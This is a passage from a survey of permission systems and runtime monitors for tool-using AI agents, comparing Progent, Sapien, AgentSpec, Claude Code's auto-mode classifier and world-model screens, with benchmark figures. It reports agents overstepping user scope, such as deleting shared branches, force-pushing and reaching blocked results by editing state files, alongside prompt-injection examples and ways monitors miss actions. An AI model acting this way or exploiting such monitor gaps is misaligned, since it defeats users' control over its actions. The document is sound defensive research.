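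*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A separate program blocks any call that the rules don't allow. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes permission to read emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack permission to messages sent to that name. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows this.

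Progent adopts a new policy automatically only if the current policy already allows every tool call that the new one would allow. A logic solver checks this condition. Any other change requires approval, so an attacker who deceives the model cannot add a permission unnoticed. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes required approval.

Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it, and the agents completed about as many tasks either way. The researchers automatically approved every added permission to imitate a careless user, so the improvement came from the rules the model wrote rather than from the approval step. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

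*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and cover only tool calls. An attack that makes the agent give the user false information would not break any rule. The approval step does not correct an initial policy that is too broad. Shi and colleagues have not yet extended the system to agents that click on a screen, where an action's arguments may be only a screen position.

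Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, can also write rules about information that the agent hasn't found yet. Suppose a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". An allowlist that includes the tools for reading transactions and sending money would let the agent send any amount to anyone. A Sapien policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to someone who sent money that week and only for the amount they sent.

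| Measure | Tool allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks ruled out on AgentDojo | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Attacks ruled out on Toolathlon | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Tasks lost on AgentDojo, out of 97, compared with no policy | 0–2 | 1–5 |

Sapien ruled out twice as many attacks on the longer tasks, but more than a third remained possible. Some tasks were lost because the model that wrote the policy had no access to the data in advance. One rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

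Once a model has written a policy, a program can apply most of it the same way every time, but a different model might have written a different policy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, does not count a system's enforcement as deterministic if a language model generates the enforcement code. By that standard, Sapien's enforcement would not count as deterministic.

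Detailed checks also take time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) estimates that looking up a permission in a fixed table takes microseconds, while reasoning about the task and where the call's arguments came from may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, an agent that makes 300 tool calls would spend 30 seconds waiting. Developers could reuse earlier decisions or skip checks on calls that seem harmless, but attackers could exploit either shortcut.

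### Whether tight limits leave enough useful work

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that tightly restricting an agent's scope makes it far less general-purpose. They recommend such agents for simple tasks that require more flexibility than ordinary software offers, such as processing insurance claims or giving standard answers to customers. The loss of generality is a serious objection to relying on limits, because many companies want agents for work they cannot specify in advance.

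More precise limits can recover some of this work. On Toolathlon, agents completed more tasks under Sapien than under allowlists. Tiffany and colleagues explain that a system that can only allow or forbid the email tool often forbids it, while one that can restrict recipients can safely allow it.

Companies can also widen limits as they gain experience. The shop could keep its daily limit of $1,000 but let the agent send refunds of up to $200, so it can help more customers without putting more money at risk. If this goes well, the shop could raise the daily limit to $2,000. But a good record with $50 refunds is only weak evidence about $200 refunds, because larger sums may attract more skilful fraudsters.

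Refused actions help the developer decide which limits to widen. If most refusals are of harmless commands that were chained with a forbidden one, the developer can rewrite the rule. If the agent keeps trying to use a token that nobody gave it, the developer has a reason to keep the limit. The figures for Claude Code suggest that users often widen limits without this kind of review, and Anthropic says that many write blanket rules for convenience. Giving each new permission an expiry date would at least make someone reconsider it.

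Widening limits with experience works best when mistakes do little harm. A shop can afford a few wrong $50 refunds while it learns how well its agent judges claims. It cannot use the same trial and error to decide whether to let the agent delete its production database, because a single mistake could cost more than the agent will ever save.

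## Checking each action as the agent runs

A company that cannot risk learning about deletions by trial and error can still check each one just before it happens, using a program called a *runtime monitor*. The monitor may apply fixed rules or use a language model's judgement, but there are some rules that no monitor can enforce if it can only watch and stop the agent.

### What a monitor can enforce

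The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

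- Each run obeys or breaks the rule on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

P(σ) means that run σ obeys the rule. The second condition is that ¬P(τ) implies ¬P(τσ) for every continuation σ of a finite run τ. The third is that ¬P(σ) implies ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a *safety property*, meaning that some specified bad thing, which need not be dangerous, never happens.

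One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. In the second state, it halts the program if the program tries to send a message and allows everything else.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule that every customer who pays must receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the service may still come, so the monitor can never establish that the seller has broken the rule. If it halts the seller while waiting, the customer certainly gets nothing. The monitor can enforce the weaker rule that a seller who has taken a payment may do nothing else until it has served that customer, but the seller can obey this rule by doing nothing at all.

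A deadline only partly solves the problem. If the seller has to deliver within 60 seconds, the monitor can detect a late delivery but cannot prevent one, because it cannot stop time from passing. If the deadline is ten of the seller's own steps, the monitor can halt the seller before the eleventh. This technically satisfies the rule but still leaves the customer without the service.

Rules against leaking information usually fail the first condition. Suppose a stranger asks a shop's agent whether a certain person is a customer, and the agent replies that it cannot discuss this. Whether the reply reveals anything depends on what the agent would have said about someone else. If it answers "no" for people who are not customers, its refusal reveals that this person is one, but a monitor cannot detect this from that conversation alone. A monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as never replying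 to questions about other people, but this would also block harmless replies.

Even an enforceable rule depends on a complete description of the forbidden step. The rule against sending works only if the monitor recognises every way to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", as Schneider puts it. The incomplete denylists that Chen and Lin measured have the same weakness. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor, or it could change the record of its own actions.

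### Rules for agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing such rules for AI agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or make the model reconsider. The checks add only milliseconds of delay.

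The researchers tried the rules on a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the robot completed 78.57% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things and 28.57% of those that created a fire hazard. With them, it completed no dangerous tasks in any of ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In a separate test, the rules caught over 90% of risky programs.

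These results cover known dangers, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test's own descriptions of the risks. The rule about pouring, for example, relies on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. In a harder test, they showed OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of the cases and had it write the rules. On the remaining cases, these rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs but only 70.96% of the hazardous robot tasks. Even in this test, the remaining cases came from the same categories as the ones o1 had seen.

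Later systems concentrate on the sequence of an agent's actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop's agent that revealed an order's details before confirming who was asking. The paper's system, Agent-C, lets a developer require that the agent successfully look up the user before revealing an order, and that the order belong to that user. If the model begins to write a call that breaks the rule, Agent-C makes it try again.

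Agents built on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, followed the rules 37.79% of the time with no guard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C reaches 100% by design because it doesn't let forbidden calls through. This score measures compliance only with the written rules, so missing rules don't lower it.

Written procedures in customer service suit this approach well. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) tested a rule-based monitor called ContrAgent on permitted and forbidden tasks from seven such settings, including a bank and a library.

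| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as the rules did, but it also stopped most of the permitted work. When the researchers switched to a weaker agent, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, while the prompt blocked 45%, down from 94%.

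ContrAgent also partly handles the kind of rule that Schneider showed to be unenforceable. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation after every refund. The agent could still send it at any time before the session ends, so ContrAgent has no action to block. Instead, it reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if no confirmation follows. A developer can also require the confirmation to be the agent's next action. ContrAgent will then reject any other action, but the agent can still stop without sending the confirmation.

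General rules work less well than rules written for one procedure. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five rules meant for any agent. Each required approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data outside. Applied to previously recorded runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of those in which an attack had succeeded, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

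The false alarms occurred mainly because the records contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every payment, whether or not anyone would have approved it. A company that logs approvals could expect fewer false alarms, though the study cannot show how many fewer.

A rule-based monitor needs conditions that a program can test, such as whether an amount exceeds $50 or whether the agent did a lookup first. Some monitors, such as *ProbGuard* (2025), also estimate how the run is likely to continue. It is much harder to write a condition for whether a user who said "tidy up the project" meant to include a colleague's files. Coding agents face such questions constantly, and their developers have begun to use a second language model to answer them.

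### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions in the user's place, in March 2026. The check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even if the user had chosen a different model for the work, according to documentation from the time that Willison quotes in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

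Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can review them later with version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside services, changes to files elsewhere and the starting of further agents.

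Fixed rules are still useful alongside a classifier. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code applies a user's rules for blocking an action, or for asking first, before the classifier evaluates it.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a model that has been told to block if in doubt answers in one word whether to block the action. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed. Because the second stage reviews only the actions that the first one stopped, it reduces false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage missed.

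The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results the tools return. Without the explanations, the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. This avoids the failure in Anthropic's security test, where a monitor missed an attack because it accepted the model's claim that the setting was simulated. Leaving out the tool results keeps them from exposing the classifier to *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or file for the agent to read. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

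When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went too far. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The chosen combination has a drawback. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job in a list of the user's jobs or made the name up.

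The classifier has to work out what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the program, not the short command that starts it. Its default instructions include more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging, or changing shared resources that the agent did not create. By default it trusts only the code repository in which the user is working, but companies can add their own servers and services.

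The written test of authorisation is strict. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it serves the user's goal. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, the user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

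When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed. If no user is present, it ends the run.

### What auto mode misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside. Anthropic calls an action overeager when the agent is trying to help but does more than the user has approved.

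| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the number of harmless calls blocked from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52. An agent that makes 500 harmless calls in a long session would still be blocked by mistake about twice on average. Users can tolerate these blocks because each usually means one more attempt, whereas a missed action may destroy a database.

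In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to shared code. The agent then tried a force-push, a command that overwrites the code's shared history, and the classifier treated the user's request as consent. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering later actions too.

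Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version did more harm than good. A likely reason is that a request in ordinary language nearly always leaves the method to the agent, so a classifier that required explicit permission for each method would block much of the work that users want done. The lower miss rate for data leaks fits this explanation, since a classifier can hardly mistake a request to tidy up code for permission to send passwords to a stranger.

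The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 actions. The set also misses overeager actions that nobody noticed, since it includes only those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier and reports that it now receives certain facts about the surroundings, such as whether a repository is public before the agent uploads code to it, and whether there is unsaved work that a command could discard. Users can no longer approve some actions, including leaks of secrets, from within auto mode. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier on artificial attacks before and after such changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of these attacks, which is some evidence that the changes help in general. Because the attacks were deliberately malicious, neither figure is an estimate of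 the miss rate for well-meaning agents.

### How people compare

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each command, and many users still work this way. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests. A careful user would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic had an outside research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

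The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Fatigue contributed to the testers' low rate, since they stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But it can't be the main explanation, because they let about five in six through even early in a session.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Another 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so adding routine human approval to auto mode would have made almost no difference in this experiment.

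The study has several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk, and they may have known less about which commands were normal. On the other hand, being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Every planted command was clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about borderline cases, where a user knows what they meant and the classifier has to guess. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and it gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers refused. Willison is convinced that constant approval requests lead to unsafe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode, and would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

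Those results come from a test by another company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempted injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode contributed little to this result, because the models themselves resisted nearly all attempts. With permission checks turned off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a company's working database. Harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

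This evidence comes from real work, but it is weaker than it looks because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions. About 6 manual sessions and 7 auto-mode sessions would then be seriously harmful, so manual approval would be slightly safer. Anthropic does not publish the numbers needed to rule this out. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

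People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of these rejections may concern the software's design rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment if reviews are rare enough for people to take each one seriously, but no one has tested how rare they need to be.

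### When the request is ambiguous

Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for maintenance work such as cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each request is clear about what the user wants but not about exactly which items the agent may touch. In one, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own.

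The agents took 253 actions that changed something. The published percentages imply that 142 of these went beyond the permitted scope and that auto mode failed to stop 115 of them (81.0%). The classifier examined and approved 64 of the 115. The other 51 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier.

When the intended command was unavailable, an agent could often get the same result by editing the file in which the system recorded its state, so these edits were not ordinary programming. Schneider described the same difficulty with sending messages. Auto mode's designers assumed that dangerous actions would mostly pass through the shell, but the agents could also carry them out by editing files, so even a perfect classifier would have let 51 of the 142 actions through. The miss rate was 92.9% on tasks that involved deleting old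 files.

The classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Both figures are far worse than Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%, but they do not contradict them. Anthropic measured the classifier alone, so its 17% is comparable to the 70.3%, not the 81.0%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic used actions that somebody had noticed and objected to, many of which would also look wrong to an outsider. Ji and colleagues chose requests in which a permitted action and a forbidden one could look the same.

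The classifier's miss rate for a given user therefore depends on how often that user's requests are ambiguous. If one harmful action in ten were like those in AmPermBench and the rest were like Anthropic's, the classifier would miss about 22% of them, rising to about 44% if half were like AmPermBench's. Nobody has published the true proportion.

### Tests of later versions

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the AmPermBench tasks in November 2026 with a newer version of Claude Code and two similar products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so these rates are not a fair way to rank the checkers.

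Claude Code's miss rate of 54% is lower than the earlier 70.3%, but this is weak evidence of improvement. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions to the same checker twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second. The checker also blocked 37% of the permitted actions, not much less than the 46% of out-of-scope actions it blocked. The difference was not large enough in any of the three products to show that the checker could tell permitted actions from out-of-scope ones.

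The new study counts only actions that reached a checker, so it doesn't update the 81%. The gap behind that figure remained in version 2.1.288. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skipped the classifier in that version. No published test seems to have repeated the full measurement on a later version.

Yang and colleagues found out why the checkers did so badly. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Under the answer key, only the user's own files were in scope, but nobody had told the agent or the checker. By auto mode's own standard, the checker should still have blocked these actions, since silence does not count as permission. But many of the permitted actions had not been explicitly authorized either,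 so a checker that always followed this standard would have blocked those too.

Switching to a stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions after the switch. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action if it gets no answer. Its mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

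The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions missed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

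Once the checker had the sentence stating the rule, showing it what the agent's tools had returned also helped. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that knows the user may cancel only their own jobs still has to find out whose job it is. In a comparison across nine models, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they had the rule but not the tool results, and 4% when they had both. Without the rule, adding the tool results did not reduce misses overall. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results therefore hurts detection more when the user has been precise. Withholding them still protects the classifier from planted instructions, a benefit this study did not test.

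Some errors remained even when the checker interpreted the rule correctly. Codex rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one round, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually citing a small or reversible effect. Its developers could prevent this with a fixed rule that blocks any poorly authorised action, whatever its risk rating.

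The added sentence had its largest effect on the agents themselves. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with changes outside the permitted scope. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the sentence included, none of them attempted an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that Claude Code completed correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues wrote these sentences from the answer key, so each one contained exactly the conditions that mattered. Users have no answer key and may leave a condition out. Suppose Alex tells an agent that it may delete any of Alex's old files in the test environment, forgetting that a colleague's demonstration will load one of them tomorrow morning. Deleting that file is within the stated scope, so comparing the action with Alex's permission gives a checker no basis for stopping it.

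## Predicting what an action will lead to

The checker could have protected the file that Alex's colleague needs if it had predicted that the demonstration would fail the next morning. Some screens try to make such predictions with a *world model*, which predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. The agent proposes an action, the world model predicts what will change and what could go wrong later, and the screen compares the prediction with a written policy. The screen then allows the action, sends it back for revision or blocks it.

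The information available to the world model limits what it can predict. It could predict the failed demonstration only if it had the colleague's calendar or a record of which programs load the file. Without either, it could predict only that someone may still need the file, which is true of most old files.

### From emulated tools to live screens

The approach grew out of testing. In 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate tools. When an agent tries to delete a file or send money, the model makes up a plausible result. A second language model then grades the run for harm. Developers can therefore test an agent on tools that would be dangerous or expensive to connect, but the simulated results may differ from what the real tools would have returned.

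*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar predictions to screen an agent's actions as it works. In one case, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get a project running. The project then runs, but other programs that depend on the old version stop working. A screen that checks only whether the command looks dangerous now would probably allow the upgrade.

Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the contents of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, and a list of policies. The model predicts the action's immediate effect and its likely effect on the rest of the task, such as creating an obstacle the agent could not remove. It does not simulate the steps in between, because such simulations tend to become inaccurate. It then lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns these into a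 risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

On 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm test, an agent running GPT-4o complied with the policies 87% of the time without a guard and 99% of the time with SafePred. The share of tasks it completed also rose from 22% to 35% with SafePred, but it processed nearly twice as much text and took about three times as long. On WASP, which tests agents with instructions planted in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%.

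These results are weak evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm. Chen and colleagues class 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. Without a guard, the agent complied with the safety policies in 41 of them, and SafePred corrected the other three. A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt also corrected those three, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but this appears to be the rate for all 100 tasks. The other published percentages imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a guard. The evidence is also weak because the policies came from the papers that introduced the two tests, so the world model was given the kinds of harm to look for.

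*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with numbers to make screening faster. It keeps a fixed-size set of numbers that summarises the run so far, and calculates how the proposed action would change it. From this predicted state it computes one score for immediate harm and another for risk that is building up over the run. It blocks the action if the first score is high, and puts the run on hold if the two scores together are high. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by applying a statistical method called conformal calibration to safe runs. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

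| Test | Dangerous runs that DreamGuard stopped | Safe runs that it stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The training runs came from SafetyDrift, in which harmless-looking steps add up to a violation. DreamGuard did much worse on the other three tests, and those results are a better guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar agent. The SafetyDrift result is also less precise than it looks. All its percentages are multiples of 1/27, so the test probably included only 27 dangerous runs and 27 safe ones.

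On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard usually intervened before the first harmful action, by 3.6 steps on average. But a screen can also intervene early by stopping nearly everything. On ASSE-Security, a version of DreamGuard that skipped the first stage of training intervened early in 63.0% of dangerous runs, compared with 34.8% for the full system. That version also stopped 92.0% of the safe runs.

Lin and colleagues then ran 100 live cases with simulated tools. Without a guard, 9 of the 48 dangerous cases ended safely, compared with 20 with SafePred and 35 with DreamGuard. The agent completed 49 of the 52 harmless tasks without a guard, 35 with SafePred and 47 with DreamGuard. SafePred looks much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' paper, partly because their compliance rate includes tasks in which the agent would have behaved well anyway. Each team found that its own system was the best, which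 is a reason to look for an independent comparison.

### Whether prediction makes agents safer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the general approach rather than a new product. They gave predictions three levels of influence:

- *No prediction:* the agent acts without a world model.
- *Advice:* the agent may ask the world model about an action, and may ignore the answer.
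- *Blocking:* the world model checks the agent's actions, and the agent has to revise any that it blocks and submit them for another check.

The experiments used HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with rules about which tools and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. Four models acted as agents, and in the main comparison each also served as its own world model. Three other models only made predictions. The table shows scores out of 100 on the digital workflows.

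| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, blocking | Completion, no prediction | Completion, advice | Completion, blocking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

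Blocking made all four agents safer on these tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. GLM-5.3-Flash improved the most in safety, but its task completion fell by 8.4 points. Advice made two of the agents slightly less safe.

Blocking was less useful in the household tasks. The share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell by 0.6 to 7.1 points for the other three agents. Blocking also increased the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) used per task. An average digital task used about 850,000 tokens instead of 135,000, or 6.3 times as many, and household tasks used about three times as many.

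Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the advice tool in the household tasks, yet its rate of confirmed safe completion was 5.5 points lower when the tool was available. It received no predictions, so they cannot have caused the drop, although the tool's description might have had some effect.

The other agents also rarely asked for advice in the household tasks. In the digital workflows, the four agents asked in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after roughly nine in ten of these requests, but at most 20% of unsafe actions became safe.

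### Accuracy and missed risks

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately, using recordings of earlier runs. They showed a model a recording up to some point and the next action, then asked whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The latest action they asked about was the sixth in the digital workflows and the third in the household tasks, counting the next action as the first.

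The main measure was *recall*, the share of risky actions that a predictor flags (100% minus the false-negative rate). For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict the effects of agents' actions, kept comparatively stable recall when it judged later actions directly, and some models' recall recovered at the third household action. Giving a predictor the full rules for the task sometimes improved recall without producing the highest accuracy.

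A predictor can be highly accurate and still miss many risky actions, because most actions are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are risky. A predictor misses 10 of the risky ones and raises false alarms on 20 harmless ones. It is right about 970 actions, or 97%, but it has missed half the risky ones, and 20 of its 30 warnings are false. A predictor that never gave a warning would miss all 20 risky actions and still be 98% accurate.

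The same problem affects one of SafePred's results. Chen and colleagues report that SafePred labelled 90.6% of steps correctly in recorded WASP runs, with a false-positive rate of 4.5%, but they do not report its false-negative rate. These figures imply that it missed about 54% of the risky steps if one step in ten was risky, or about 29% if one in five was.

Predicting a recorded run is harder in one respect than screening an action, because judging the fourth action correctly also requires predicting what the agent will do in the meantime. Suppose an agent has drafted a report that contains private names and might remove them before publication. A warning would be reasonable, but it counts as a false alarm if the agent removed the names in the recorded run. A screen only needs to estimate how likely the harm is. Low recall for later actions is still a serious problem for these screens,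 because catching delayed harm is the main reason to use them.

### When the prediction is wrong or ignored

Zhao and colleagues also altered the predictions to find out whether their content mattered. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital workflows.

| What the screen used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---:|---:|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
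| The real risk verdict, with unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| A reversed verdict, with advice to match | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| The result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversing the screen's verdicts gave the highest safety score, but the agent completed little of its work. Most actions are harmless, so a reversed screen blocks most of them, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. With Gemini, reversing the verdicts produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

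Zhao and colleagues conclude from the results with unrelated text that safety gains can persist when predictions are corrupted. This holds for corrupted explanations, but the screen still had the real verdict on each action. The experiment suggests that Qwen needed the explanations to finish tasks but not to stay safe. Gemini became less safe and less productive when its explanations were missing, irrelevant or garbled.

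The last row of the table shows the results when predictions are correct, since the screen has observed what the action does. With Qwen, this was no safer than using the world model's guess. The safety score also barely changed with GLM, but with Gemini it rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and completion rose slightly. Better predictions can therefore help, but some violations remained with all three models. The trial covers only one action, and a later action can still cause harm.

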